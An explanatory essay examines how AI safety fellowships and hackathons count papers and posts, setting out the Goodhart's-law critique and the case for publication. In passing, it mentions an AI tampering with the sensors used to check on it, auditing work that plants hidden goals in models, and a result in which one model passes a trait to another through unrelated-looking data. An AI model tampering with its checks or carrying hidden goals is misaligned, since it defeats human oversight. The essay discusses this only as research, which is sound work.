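# The Goodhart critique of paper and post counts in AI safety training programs

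## What do AI safety training programs count?

AI safety is the field of research that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Field-building means recruiting and training people for that field. Much of it happens in hackathons, fellowships and mentorship programs, which depend on donors and sponsors and show their value by counting papers, forum posts, conference acceptances, citations and jobs. On LessWrong and the EA Forum, two discussion sites that many people in AI safety read, some writers object that rewarding these outputs draws people away from harder and more valuable work. They often cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target.

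### From a weekend to a year

A hackathon, or research sprint, is a short event, usually held over a weekend, in which teams produce a small research project. Apart Research, an organisation that works mostly online, runs many of them. At one recent event, teams across Latin America, Africa and Asia-Pacific had 48 hours to write a report of four to eight pages on a topic in AI safety, security or governance. Apart invites the most promising participants into its Studio, where they spend four to six weeks turning their idea into a proposal. Some of them then join a fellowship of four to six months, in which they aim to produce a conference paper. Apart selects on research output at every stage. It says the high dropout is deliberate, because it would rather concentrate support on a few people than help everyone finish.

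Fellowships last months, and the larger ones pay a stipend. MATS, originally ML Alignment and Theory Scholars, describes itself as the largest fellowship in AI safety. It pairs new researchers with mentors for about three months. According to its guide for applicants (MATS, 2026), most fellows run an independent project, which they scope with their mentor in the early weeks. A research manager checks in, helps with stalled work and can advise on conference submissions. Fellows complete two milestones, usually a research plan and then a poster at a closing symposium, and the milestones do not include a finished paper.

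About three quarters of fellows continue into an extension of 6 to 12 funded months. Selection depends on mentor endorsement and a double-blind review of the two milestones. Extensions make up about 60% of all the time fellows spend at MATS, so many of the papers are probably finished during them. For its winter 2027 program, MATS offers $6,400 a month, housing, meals, travel and up to $16,000 a month for computing.

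Philanthropy pays for much of this. MATS credits Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy with keeping its programs running. By one estimate, Coefficient Giving supplies well over half of the philanthropic money in AI safety. AI companies run fellowships too. OpenAI's current one runs from September 2026 to February 2027. When Anthropic announced its six-month program, its stated goal was for every fellow to finish with a paper as first or joint first author.

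A spring 2026 estimate was that 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows would finish programs of this kind that year. MATS moved to three programs a year in 2026 to expand its capacity. By its own count, it had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025.

### Goodhart's law

Programs would like to know whether their fellows will go on to do research that makes AI safer. Nobody can measure that directly, so programs and their funders use proxies, which are measurable things that usually go along with it. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, warned that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the idea from Goodhart through a reformulation by Keith Hoskin to Marilyn Strathern, who popularised it. The usual wording now is "When a measure becomes a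 target, it ceases to be a good measure."

That slogan covers several different failures. *Goodhart Taxonomy* (Scott Garrabrant, 2017) separated four of them, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defined them more formally.

The mildest form of the problem comes from choosing by a noisy proxy. Write the measure as M = G + noise, where G is the thing one cares about. Picking the highest M selects partly for G and partly for noise. Suppose research quality and noise both follow bell curves of equal width. An applicant who scores four points above average on publications will then, on average, be only two points above average in quality. The count therefore overstates the quality of the people at the top of the list. But as Garrabrant points out, if noise is the only problem, the candidate with the highest score is still the best bet.

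A worse failure is raising the proxy without raising its cause. Garrabrant's example is someone who notices that basketball players are tall and takes up basketball to grow taller. Research ability leads to papers, but a program could also get more publications to report by rewriting its fellows' drafts and steering them to easy venues, which would not make the fellows better at research.

Then there is gaming. People who know the measure will aim at it, as when a would-be professional basketball player lies about his height. The EA Forum's *Goodhart's Law* entry has a case nearer to hand, a university that promotes researchers by how many papers they publish, where someone might cut one paper into three incomplete ones to get the promotion. (Garrabrant's remaining form concerns extreme values, where the usual relationship can vanish. The tallest man on record needed leg braces to walk.)

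El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which pushing a measure too far does nothing for the goal, from a strong law, under which it damages the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on the gap between measure and goal, especially on how often that gap is enormous. For papers, this means that a good average correlation between publications and value is not enough to show how much harm comes from rewarding publications. That also depends on how often a paper that scores very well is worthless or harmful.

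Academic publishing may be a large-scale example of Goodhart's law. Fire and Guestrin (2019), in *Over-optimization of academic publishing metrics*, analysed more than 120 million papers and concluded that the number of publications is no longer a good metric. Papers had become shorter on average, while author lists, reference lists and self-citations had grown. Researchers who started in the 1950s had a few coauthors over 25 years, while those who started in the 1990s averaged more than 60 over a similar span. Fire and Guestrin read these trends as support for the hypothesis that the metrics have become targets, since writing shorter papers with more coauthors is an easy way to lengthen a publication list. The trends don't prove this, because science has also become more collaborative for reasons unrelated to promotion, and a study of trends can't separate those reasons from the effect of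 targeting metrics.

### What Apart and MATS report

In an appeal to donors, Apart Research reported 45 hackathons, more than 5,000 participants, 485 research reports, 105 fellows and 22 peer-reviewed publications as of November 2025. There was about one report for every ten participants and one publication for every five fellows, but these ratios aren't individual success rates, because teams share reports and coauthors share papers. Apart also lists 30 job placements and a paper selected for an oral presentation at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. It regards publications as the professional credential that lets people change careers, so the 22 papers are both part of how its program is supposed to work and evidence that it does.

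Costs are also given per person and per output. Apart asks donors for about $1,000 to put one participant through the Studio, $5,000 for a fellow and $12,500 for a hackathon of 300 or more people. The Bogotá hub of the three-region event described above spent about $3,430. Thirty-three people attended on the first day and the hub produced 11 projects, so it spent $104 per participant, about $310 per finished report and $860 for each of the four projects that won a prize or an honorable mention. Those figures exclude the organiser's unpaid time and the prizes, judging and platform, which Apart covered centrally. Most of the participants had never done AI safety research before, and a price per report doesn't measure what that first attempt was worth to them or whether any of them carried on.

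MATS makes three claims at the top of its website: 75% of alumni from before 2026 now work in the field, fellows have produced more than 215 publications, and those publications have more than 17,000 citations and an h-index of 59 (59 papers with at least 59 citations each). In January 2026, its guide for applicants listed 160 papers, 7,800 citations and an h-index of 40. Old papers keep gaining citations long after their authors have left the program, so such an increase is weak evidence of how recent fellows are doing.

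*MATS fellow selection* (2026), a set of 31 analyses dated 10 May 2026, contains a more detailed record. It names no author or issuing organisation, but it is most likely an internal MATS document, because whoever wrote it had MATS's application data, mentor evaluations and alumni records, and made recommendations for the next admissions round. One of the analyses, *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, gives the number of fellows in each cohort with at least one tracked publication. Cohort numbers ending in .0 refer to main programs and those ending in .1 to extensions.

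| Cohort | Fellows tracked | With a publication | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 26 | 14 | 54% |
| 5.1 | 25 | 19 | 76% |
| 6.0 | 42 | 26 | 62% |
| 6.1 | 33 | 31 | 94% |
| 7.0 | 27 | 19 | 70% |
| 7.1 | 46 | 37 | 80% |
| 8.0 | 21 | 10 | 48% |
| 8.1 | 75 | 47 | 63% |
| 9.0 | 87 | 12 | 14% |

The gap between 6.1, where 31 of 33 fellows published, and 6.0, where 26 of 42 did, partly reflects how the table counts fellows. Each fellow appears only under the latest cohort they attended, so anyone who did the main program and then the extension is counted under 6.1. The 6.1 fellows had therefore won an extension and had many more months to write than the 6.0 fellows, who stopped after three months. Adding the two rows together gives 57 of 75, or 76%. The same sum for cohort 7 gives 56 of 73, or 77%.

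The figure for cohort 9.0, 12 of 87, is low because those fellows had had only about six months to publish when the analysis came out, compared with about two years for cohort 6.0. A research project that takes a year can't be published within six months, so the low figure is not evidence that 9.0 was a weaker group.

### Papers as a way in

Publications also count in admissions. About 2,200 people applied for cohort 10.0, about 600 reached the stage at which mentors review applications, and about 120 received offers. A central review scored applicants for cohorts 8.0 and 9.0 on research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation. The publication-record score contributed more than anything else in those applications to predicting who would publish afterwards, and the analysis's author recommends keeping it.

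The models predict publication moderately well, but the samples are small. A common measure is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen fellow who published above one who didn't, where 50% is no better than guessing. In the analysis, this chance is 78% for cohort 8.0 and 75% for cohort 9.0. But the 8.0 figure is based on 21 fellows, with a margin of error from 56% to 97%, and the author tested each model on the same fellows used to build it, which makes almost any model look better than it is. It is also unsurprising that past papers predict future ones. A program that admits people who already publish will have publications to report later, whether or not it taught them anything.

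It is less clear whether the score predicts anything besides more papers. The summary page, *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, also calls it a consistent signal for mentors' ratings of fellows. But in *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, no application item was a strong predictor in all three cohorts studied, and all the items together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. Applications of any kind seem to be a weak guide to how someone will perform.

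In the third quarter of 2025, MATS surveyed former fellows about how the program had made a difference to them, and 123 replied. Greater research or technical skill was named by 32, a stronger resume by 30, professional connections by 24 and a reference from their mentor by 21. The written summary of the results ranks skill below connections and resume, but the table beside it puts skill narrowly first. The resume, connections and reference answers together outnumber the skill answers, though one person may have given several of them. The survey was voluntary and drew mostly on engaged and successful alumni, so the results probably make the program look better than it is. In its guide, MATS tells applicants to reconsider if they mainly want "an academic credential or resume signal", yet 30 respondents credited the program with a stronger resume.

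Critics worry that once papers and posts help people get funding, jobs and places, programs and fellows will drift towards projects that reliably produce them, and away from harder work that might do more for safety but has less to show after three months.

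## How could rewarding papers and posts hold back research?

Critics think rewarding papers and posts could hold back research in three ways. Funders can drop researchers who have published nothing, fellows can spend their months on whatever will produce a paper, and programs can admit people who are mainly good at producing papers. Each could happen without the others, and program organizers have a different answer to each.

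### Which projects survive

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who has mentored at MATS, described a model of how funding determines which projects go ahead. Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Wentworth compares the field to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is there.

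In the model, two invented newcomers, Alice and Bob, have computer science degrees and join a program like MATS or get a short grant. Alice chooses eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even where people can't check the answer. Bob chooses debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. After a few months Alice understands much better why her problem is hard. She correctly concludes that she is making no progress and moves to technical governance. In other versions she burns out, or her funders notice that she has produced nothing. Bob has some toy results and feels that he is making progress, so he continues and his funders keep paying him.

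The funders can't measure how much Bob's work helps humanity survive, but they can see that he is making progress on something, so they reward that. When this happens across a field, most people end up working on easy problems, even though nobody in this story is gaming anything. Wentworth grants that the easy problems might happen to be the right ones, but argues that selection would favour them either way.

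Wentworth doesn't think selection explains everything, though. A third character, Carol, also starts on eliciting latent knowledge and runs into the difficulty that an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees nowhere to start, and turns back to something easier. She justifies the switch afterwards, for example on the grounds that the easier version will still be useful. Carol would avoid the hard problem even if funders didn't count papers, so a program that stopped rewarding output might save Alice's project without helping Carol's. Wentworth's remedy for Carol's case is to recruit different people, with roughly the technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, because he finds that they tend to see where to start.

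The model has a large gap because Wentworth assumes that most alignment researchers are working on the wrong things and refers readers to other posts for the argument. Several replies to *The Field of AI Alignment* challenged that assumption. One commenter thought Wentworth was far too confident that Alice's and Bob's problems were dead ends, since the theoretical objections don't rule out a patchwork solution and people who stop at the first obstacle will never find one. If so, Alice should have kept going, as Bob did.

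Another commenter accused Wentworth of a nirvana fallacy, that is, of dismissing real progress because it fell short of a full solution. The commenter compared him to the language researchers who used to call neural networks shallow pattern matchers and had to retreat as the networks improved. Wentworth answered that most work in any field is bad, and that his objection was to the most popular work being bad. The commenter replied that popularity had been a poor guide in mainstream AI too, where the paper on scaling laws for language models went almost unnoticed when it came out. Wentworth then agreed that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, might plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have.

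An earlier complaint about MATS was partly about interpretability. In the *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (2023), Juan Gil, Ryan Kidd and other MATS staff reported that a third of final projects involved evaluations or demonstrations of AI models and a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network's computations. A commenter said this seemed to partly confirm worries about "Goodhart-ing" on projects with quick feedback and legible results, at the expense of speculative and neglected ones. Kidd replied that MATS was mainly a program for research on systems like today's, and that projects that often "touch reality" tend to have the highest expected value. MATS had also supported more speculative work, including agent foundations (the mathematical theory of what goal-directed systems are), partly to hedge its bets.

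Kidd's defence is stronger than it may sound. Researchers who reason at length without checking against anything often go wrong without noticing, and an experiment can at least give them a result they didn't expect. So a project can be good because it is legible. When asked what shares they would expect without Goodharting, the commenter guessed, with little confidence, perhaps half the actual figures or less. The two sides were therefore arguing about whether these topics should make up about half of a cohort or about a quarter, and a count of projects can't show whether MATS arrived at its mix through conviction or incentives.

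Kidd added that MATS had turned away only about two people who offered to mentor, so the mix of topics mostly reflected who had volunteered. But he said that funders' preferences partly shaped the choice of mentors, and that he was looking for other funders so that MATS could back more speculative research. His comment about funders is the nearest thing to direct evidence for Wentworth's mechanism, although funders may prefer these topics on their merits.

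MATS has since become much more selective about mentors, accepting 27% of those who applied for its winter 2026 program. In 2025 a critic accused it of removing nearly all the mentors who worked on the real technical problems. Kidd said that the complaint concerned two people, that both did important research, and that a committee including experts in their field had informed a difficult decision. The critic later conceded that his comment had been low-effort and called MATS the most impressively well-run organisation he had encountered, but he still thought the field as a whole drifts away from the hard problems. Nobody in these exchanges produced a record of which projects lost support and why, so the case that funding weeds out the harder projects consists of a thought experiment and a few disputed examples.

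### How fellows spend their time

Incentives can also change what people do once they are in a program. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has mentored at MATS, described this in LessWrong comments in about November 2025. At a recent cohort's poster session, a large majority of the projects looked to him like fairly "shallow" investigations. He acknowledged that deep scientific work is hard to finish in three months, but it bothered him that few of the projects seemed even to be heading in that direction.

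He compared this with his own 2017 internship under the researcher Owain Evans, when he spent three months mostly thinking about AI safety. He came out with some blog posts but nothing particularly legible. He thinks the time nudged him towards deeper thinking later, though he finds it hard to say how much it helped.

Ngo doesn't blame mentors. He argued that even when a mentor wants fellows to think carefully, a legible project will do the most for a fellow's career. (He has since tried choosing fellows who would be happy without one.) Some mentors do encourage what he would like. According to the *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, a few explicitly played down research outputs and told fellows to change direction often, so as to develop better taste in problems. MATS said it expected more impact from fellows' later careers than from what they produced during the program. But fellows who follow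 such mentors' advice put themselves at a disadvantage, because the next employer or grantmaker will see how little they produced but not the taste they developed.

Some figures from the summer 2023 cohort weigh against Ngo's impression. Fellows rated their understanding of the main alignment agendas 1.75 points higher, on a ten-point scale, at the end than at the start. Mentors rated how strongly they supported each fellow's research continuing, and gave 46% of projects a 9 or a 10. These results make it harder to believe that fellows had simply stopped learning so that they could write, but they don't refute Ngo, because they come from people with a stake in the answer and from a cohort two years before his comments.

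A junior researcher who replied to Wentworth said that almost all junior researchers have an incentive to "paper grind" for longer than they should. The researcher had stopped six months earlier, was much happier, and would have stopped sooner if short grants hadn't required visible progress. Hard problems require deep understanding, which may not be needed for problems that can be finished during a program like MATS. Another commenter described burning out in the rush to get something done, and asked funders to accept "slow work", in which many small failures eventually add up.

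The first of these writers also conceded that one good paper is well worth writing, because it shows that a newcomer can do the research and makes their next application easier. This suggests that the harm comes from later papers, which add less to a researcher's credibility but take just as long to write. A program that reports its total number of papers gives a fellow's fourth paper the same weight as their first.

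Free time to think also has drawbacks. One researcher who spent a good while on high-level strategy when entering the field said it mostly left them stressed, confused and demotivated, because they kept second-guessing whether any project was worth doing. They thought it might have made them a better researcher, but that people can overdo it.

The sharpest dispute over what fellows should do when a project drifts concerned Anthropic's fellowship, which aimed for every fellow to finish with a paper. A commenter complained that two of the papers from one round, apparently out of six, were not about AI safety at all. One was *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, which presents tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. The commenter acknowledged that it had a section on AI risk but said that most of it was about something else. The abstract partly supports each side, since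 "advanced AI risks" is one of its four categories of task and the others are counting, regression and deduction puzzles. In its post on the work, Anthropic drew the safety lesson that evaluators need to test models at both short and long reasoning lengths.

The other paper introduced a way to train models on tasks for which nobody has labelled the right answers. The commenter thought this was among the research topics most likely to boost capabilities. The paper's safety case relied on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models fall for common misconceptions and so measures knowledge more than honesty. The method also works by making a model's answers consistent with each other, and a model with bad values could be consistent too. In March 2026 Anthropic published a follow-up in which MATS and Anthropic fellows tested techniques of this kind against three realistic challenges to their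 safety, and none did reliably well on all three. So the method did lead to safety research, but the results so far support some of the commenter's doubts.

A defender of the program thought it healthy if a sixth of the projects ended up not mainly about safety and another sixth served both purposes, because research often ends somewhere other than where it was heading. He asked whether fellows who had spent months on a project and found something interesting but unrelated to safety should just not publish, and have nothing to show for their fellowship. He also made the good point that the safety findings in the paper would then have gone unpublished too. But when he argued that fellows need something to show for their time, he was using the pressure Ngo described as a justification. Fellows in that position gain by publishing whatever they found, and it would be harsh to ask them not to,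 so the remedy would have to come from whoever decides what counts as a successful fellowship.

Almost all the evidence on how output measures affect fellows' time is anecdotal: one mentor's observations from walking past some posters, a few researchers' accounts of their own careers, and two contested papers. The accounts are consistent with each other, but people who were content with their paper-writing had less reason to comment.

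### Who applies and who gets in

In *AI Safety Undervalues Founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd argued that the field gives too little status to people who start organisations. In the discussion that followed, he said that the bar for admission to MATS had risen with every program for four years. This astonished Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong. He thought it was obvious that the median participant had been getting worse for several cohorts. He said that by the end of a program, half the participants couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk.

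Kidd pointed to MATS's acceptance rate, which had fallen to 4.3% by 2025. Habryka answered that a falling rate was the premise of his argument. As a program becomes more sought after, more people shape themselves to get in, which puts more pressure on the measures it uses to select them. Habryka is right that the rate proves little. By Kidd's own figures, applications to be fellows were growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of researchers MATS deployed was growing only 1.25-fold. That gap lowers the acceptance rate regardless of how good the extra applicants are.

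Kidd's better evidence was that job placements, coding test scores and mentors' ratings of fellows had all risen consistently, though he had no charts prepared. Habryka guessed that the ratings had gone up because MATS had added mentors who mostly wanted machine-learning skill, which is also what the richest employers want. Kidd said this was basically correct and called it "a feature, not a bug". More and more mentors cared mainly about whether a fellow could do research, and many of them thought people could learn strategy on the job.

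The two men largely agree about what MATS selects for and disagree about whether the field needs it. It remains unclear whether the rise in mentors' ratings means that fellows have improved, and Habryka asked for figures that would help answer this, broken down by mentor over time. If the same mentors give higher marks than they used to, fellows have probably improved at whatever those mentors value, but if the rise comes only from new mentors, it reflects a change in who is marking. MATS's admissions analyses don't resolve this because they compare fellows' ratings with their applications, not with each mentor's earlier marks.

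Someone who had attended both the fourth and the eighth cohorts guessed that quality had gone down slightly. The earlier cohort had more people who impressed them, but also more who were very incompetent. Some fellows in the later cohort seemed never to have thought about existential risk, though most were very concerned about it. Another commenter offered an explanation that doesn't involve Goodharting. The program first recruited people who had cared about AI safety for years, and once they had been through it, the program had to find other people for its later, larger cohorts. Ngo shared some of Habryka's disappointment but not his test. He would rather find people who want to understand very deeply how intelligence works than people who care about existential risk. When critics disagree about which quality is missing, it is hard to show that a proxy has stopped tracking it.

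Kidd's own post also applies the argument to work outside research. He thinks status draws would-be founders and organisers away from the work they would do best, though he admits a conflict of interest as a founder himself. The spring 2026 estimate put more than 2,000 fellows in about 20 research programs, but only about 300 in about seven programs for other kinds of work. Research vacancies reportedly attracted dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies often attracted between none and five. The estimate came from people who were launching a program to fill this gap. People who could run projects or organisations have a reason to train as researchers first, because employers recognise a research fellowship as a credential. Some experienced managers think this order is sensible, since they find it easier to teach a technical person to lead than to teach a leader the technical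 side.

### What a weak proxy costs

When Kidd compared MATS with SPAR, a larger, remote and part-time program, Habryka said that accepting everyone would clearly be bad too. He did not claim that MATS would do better to admit people at random. A selection measure can be worth using even if it is poor and getting worse.

Suppose, for illustration, that paper counts and true research value both follow bell curves, with each measured in standard deviations from its average. If the correlation between them is *r*, people who score *m* on papers will on average score *r* × *m* on value. The top 10% by papers average about 1.75 on papers, so they average about 1.75 × *r* on value. The correlations in the table are invented, because nobody has measured the real one.

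| How the program picks its 10% | Correlation with value | Average value of those picked | Share of the most valuable 1% who get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| By value itself | 1.0 | 1.75 | 100% |
| By papers | 0.5 | 0.88 | about 52% |
| By papers, after gaming | 0.2 | 0.35 | about 22% |
| By lottery | 0 | 0 | 10% |

Even after heavy gaming, choosing people by their papers works better than a lottery. But gaming has removed more than half of the advantage, and the program now misses nearly four in five of the very best people. Missing them matters a great deal if MATS is right that most of its impact comes from its most promising fellows.

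The table assumes that the way a program chooses applicants doesn't change how valuable they are. But if competing for papers leads everyone to spend time on less important work, the whole pool gets worse, including the people at the top. With a correlation of 0.5, the pool would have to lose 0.88 standard deviations of value before a lottery without that competition did better. With a correlation of 0.2, a loss of 0.35 would be enough. Whether the real loss is close to either figure depends on how applicants and fellows spend their time, which is the part of the critique with the least data.

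## What is the case for counting papers and posts?

Unlike the critics, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, thinks AI safety researchers outside universities publish too little. He thinks funders should push them to publish more.

### Reaching people outside the field

*Publish or Perish* (Krueger, 2023), a short LessWrong note, condenses several conversations in which Krueger urged researchers to write up their work for machine learning venues. They answered that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy to learn. Krueger concluded that this was an incentive problem, and so "your funding needs to be conditional on you producing legible outputs". He added, cynically by his own account, that staying out of journals also protects researchers from more experienced people who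 might find their mistakes or overtake them.

A commenter who had shown LessWrong articles to people working in machine learning offered some evidence that outsiders ignore forum posts. Some of these people had never heard of the author and assumed that journals had good reasons for rejecting the work. Others found so little code or mathematics in it that they couldn't even call it wrong. *Why you should publish your research in academic fashion* (Waschke-Wischedag, 2023), a post on the EA Forum, argued that most researchers will never notice work that appears only on a few websites.

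David Manheim's support for Krueger is notable because he co-wrote the 2018 paper on variants of Goodhart's law. He argued that publication is a public good whose benefits go mostly to other people, so researchers who consider only their own interests will publish too little. He also warned that it is easy to believe you are making progress on work that reviewers would quickly recognise as a duplicate of something you hadn't read.

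The best reply came from a commenter who works on both neuroscience and AI safety and had written no peer-reviewed papers on alignment in two years of full-time work. The commenter separated figuring things out from communicating them, first to people who worry about AI risk and then to machine learning researchers. Grants, jobs and status already go to visible signs of progress, so everyone has a reason to neglect figuring things out. For some projects, getting into a conference would cut the time left for research and for talking to close colleagues by half or more, and the loss would be larger if the conference affected which project the person chose. The commenter reached neuroscientists by writing posts for them and emailing them, and some replied that hardly anyone else had ever read their peer-reviewed paper closely.

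Manheim answered that few people are so proactive, and that the commenter had a PhD. Many fellows are early-career researchers without one, who struggle to be taken seriously unless they have something to show.

When Manheim and a collaborator, Issa Rice, turned a forum post into a paper, Rice logged 89 hours on the conversion, after spending perhaps 20 on writing the post. Manheim spent another 20 to 60 hours on the conversion. At the top of that range, it took nearly four weeks of full-time work, more than a quarter of a three-month fellowship. Manheim thought the extra writing, figures and citations had improved the work, but the scholarly style and the struggle with page margins had not. This was only one paper, but it suggests that much of the time spent on publishing improves the work.

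Both sides liked the compromise of preprints, papers that researchers post online without waiting for review. Preprints take less time, and outsiders can find and cite them, but researchers get less feedback.

Incentives have also changed since Krueger wrote his note in 2023. Back then, someone living on grants from AI safety donors might have had little reason to write for outsiders. Today's fellows have a reason, because MATS and Apart show donors their publication totals and employers look for papers. About two years after the note, Manheim reviewed it and saw "significant movement in this direction", though he still called its message neglected. Krueger's argument therefore supports teaching fellows to write for outsiders, but it is now a weaker reason to put more pressure on them to publish.

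### An outside check on insiders

Papers might also help donors who can't judge the research themselves. A 2024 argument about AI Safety Camp, which runs part-time team projects for newcomers, shows how hard it is to do without papers.

When the camp was raising money on Manifund, a site where donors choose projects to fund, a critic went through the papers listed there. All but two dated from 2021 or earlier. To judge how good the camp was now that it had competitors, the critic looked only at the two later papers. One was in a second-tier journal and the other was at a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Neither was in the main program of a top conference.

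Remmelt Ellen, one of the organisers, replied that this was an appeal to prestige, which programs can game. The camp didn't steer people towards highly selective venues, which in his view don't necessarily select for research that helps prevent extinction. Its purpose was to let newcomers learn by doing and find out whether the work suited them. He pointed to about 50 outputs, including forum posts, and invited the critic to read some. He treated publications as a "sanity check" on a round after it had ended. Some papers had come out even though nobody was optimising for them, and he would have been concerned if papers, grants and jobs had declined in later rounds.

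The critic admitted that prestige was a flawed guide, but saw no alternative except their own judgement, which might be biased. In subjects that academics already care about, peer review at least shows that work is new, clearly explained and above some minimum standard. Judging the posts by reading them was difficult because they covered many areas, and the critic lacked the time and expertise for most of them. The critic did assess one post, which they estimated had taken 24 person-weeks, and rated it slightly below one of their own that had taken nine. A member of the team behind the post objected that the true figure was 12 to 15 weeks, and that the team were beginners working about ten hours a week.

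Ellen also relied on reputation when it suited him. He had promoted some writing which argued that nobody could keep advanced AI under control, and the critic thought it was probably crankery. Ellen replied that its author had received $170,000 from a funder and that a well-known researcher had spent six hours discussing the argument. People who can't evaluate work directly seem to rely on somebody's endorsement, and a conference reviewer at least has no stake in the camp.

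Ellen's distinction between a check and a target is still useful. If organisers look at publications only afterwards, and little depends on the result, nobody has a reason to change a project to get one, so the count remains as good a sign of quality as it was before. But the organisers' intentions don't determine whether the count is a check or a target. Donors reading the Manifund page considered the papers when deciding whether to give, and a camp that lost donations over them would be tempted to aim for more next time. A donor could avoid some of this by treating a missing publication record as a reason to look more closely and giving no extra credit for a long one.

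A check also has to be something a program can fail. All but two of the papers date from before 2022, so on papers alone the camp's record looks like the decline that Ellen said would concern him. There may be an innocent explanation, since papers appear late and lists can be incomplete. Ellen would have weighed grants and jobs too, but he left that analysis to the critic.

The value of peer review as a check depends on the reviewers. One physicist wrote on LessWrong that the only useful thing reviewers had ever done for their papers was to find a typo in an equation. Reviewers may also dislike the subject. Jakub Growiec, an economics professor who has co-written a paper on existential risk from AI and economic growth, titled his account of the experience *Publishing academic papers on transformative AI is a nightmare*. His complaint is about economics journals rather than machine learning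 conferences, but it fits Ellen's point that a venue can be selective about the wrong things.

### Competing for status without papers

If funders stopped counting papers, researchers would still compete for money and recognition. One commenter argued that LessWrong and its more selective sister site, the Alignment Forum, lack machine learning's standards of rigour, so trends, personality and celebrity help decide which research people admire. On this view, researchers benefit from announcing new research directions, coining terms, using mathematics that impresses readers without leading to a useful claim, and winning insiders' approval. A commenter on *Publish or Perish* quoted the economist Robin Hanson making a similar point about amateur scholars generally, who he said lose their early lead because they rely on informal conversation, personal connections and the perceived consensus of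 a few fellow enthusiasts.

This seems right, but machine learning has the same problems. The commenter who made the argument linked to an older critique that faulted that field's papers for showy mathematics and suggestive new terminology, despite peer review. The commenter also thought people who believe AI could end the world might be less willing than most to publish just for their careers.

Forum posts have their own measure, karma, which is roughly the sum of the votes readers give an author. Simon Lermen, who attended two MATS cohorts, wanted admissions to look beyond academic records, coding and machine learning experience. He suggested "something like LessWrong karma but harder to Goodhart". His example was a fellow who had built a benchmark for AI psychosis, in which chatbots feed users' delusions. Karma is appealing because an applicant with a lot of it has at least thought about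 AI safety in public, which a coding test can't show.

But karma comes from the community's own readers, so a funder can't use it to learn whether the community is wrong. It would probably reward coining terms and courting insiders, the behavior that worried the other commenter. Posts also take much less work to write than papers, so it's easier to produce many of them just to raise the score. In late 2025, Celia Ford noted in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that people join the Alignment Forum by winning the trust of existing members, and that working on alignment professionally isn't enough.

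Basing grants on posts might also harm online discussion. One LessWrong commenter suspected that online debate works as well as it does partly because no money depends on it, and that it would become politicised if funders used it to award grants. Researchers already compete for career advancement through academic papers, so counting papers would do less of this harm.

### Learning to finish

A newcomer who abandons every project at the interesting stage never learns to run the last experiment or answer an obvious objection. The evidence that publishing teaches these skills comes mainly from MATS's review of extension 5.1, which ran from April to July 2024 with 36 fellows.

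Most of those fellows felt they had only just built momentum in the ten-week main program and were far from having publishable results. The extension gave them time to finish. About 75% released their results in some form, such as a paper, a forum post or code. MATS gives inconsistent figures for peer-reviewed papers. In one place it reports that 57% of that 75% had work accepted at a conference (about 43% of the cohort), and in another that 57% of the whole cohort published a peer-reviewed paper. It recommended that later rounds keep encouraging publication and "emphasizing legible outputs".

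Many fellows said that the extension was often the only stage at which they produced legible work. One called it the most valuable part of MATS because she said it gave her more time to explore independently and collaborate more widely, so the extra months may have helped more than the papers did. The NeurIPS deadline fell on 22 May, about seven weeks after the extension began, and MATS says that such deadlines influenced what fellows focused on. That influence could be healthy discipline or the narrowing that critics worry about.

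Five months later, most respondents were doing some work related to AI safety, but 17% had found no job. Most fellows had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. Only 18 people answered the follow-up and there was no comparison group, so these results can't show whether writing papers improved anyone's skills or prospects.

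Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, recommended his company's fellowship program, saying the quality of its research had really impressed him and singling out *Subliminal Learning*. *Subliminal Learning* showed that one model can pass a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. For example, if a model prompted to love owls generates strings of numbers, a copy of the same base model trained on those numbers comes to prefer owls too.

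*Subliminal Learning* is an important result, and it shows that fellows can produce deep work. But it doesn't show that counting papers is useful. A count gives it the same weight as a forgettable workshop submission. Hubinger recognised the paper's quality by reading it. If a program's value lies mostly in a few papers like *Subliminal Learning*, the total is a poor measure of that value. A program that pushed its fellows to write two safe papers instead of one risky one could double its count and miss out on its best result.

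### Would a better number help?

In 2025, Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who co-supervised *Subliminal Learning*, proposed making alignment auditing a "numbers-go-up" science. Auditors examine a model for hidden problems, such as a goal that its developers didn't intend. Researchers can plant such a problem and measure how often an automated auditor finds it. Marks hoped to develop that success rate into a measure of the field's progress.

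He was dissatisfied with how the field now judges research. He wrote that a project gets one bit of feedback, which is how well people receive the finished paper. A few prominent people set the direction, newcomers don't know what to work on, and nobody can easily tell which approaches are working.

Richard Ngo, who had complained of shallow MATS projects, thought that several of these supposed problems were signs of a healthy science. In his view, junior researchers should be unsure what to work on, because the subject is confusing. Research gets its feedback from reality, and learning to judge one's own work is the main skill a scientist needs. He argued that if physicists after Galileo had picked a number to maximise, they would have lost most of what followed, because they couldn't have known which number mattered. He thought bad metrics were worse than none because they mislead people.

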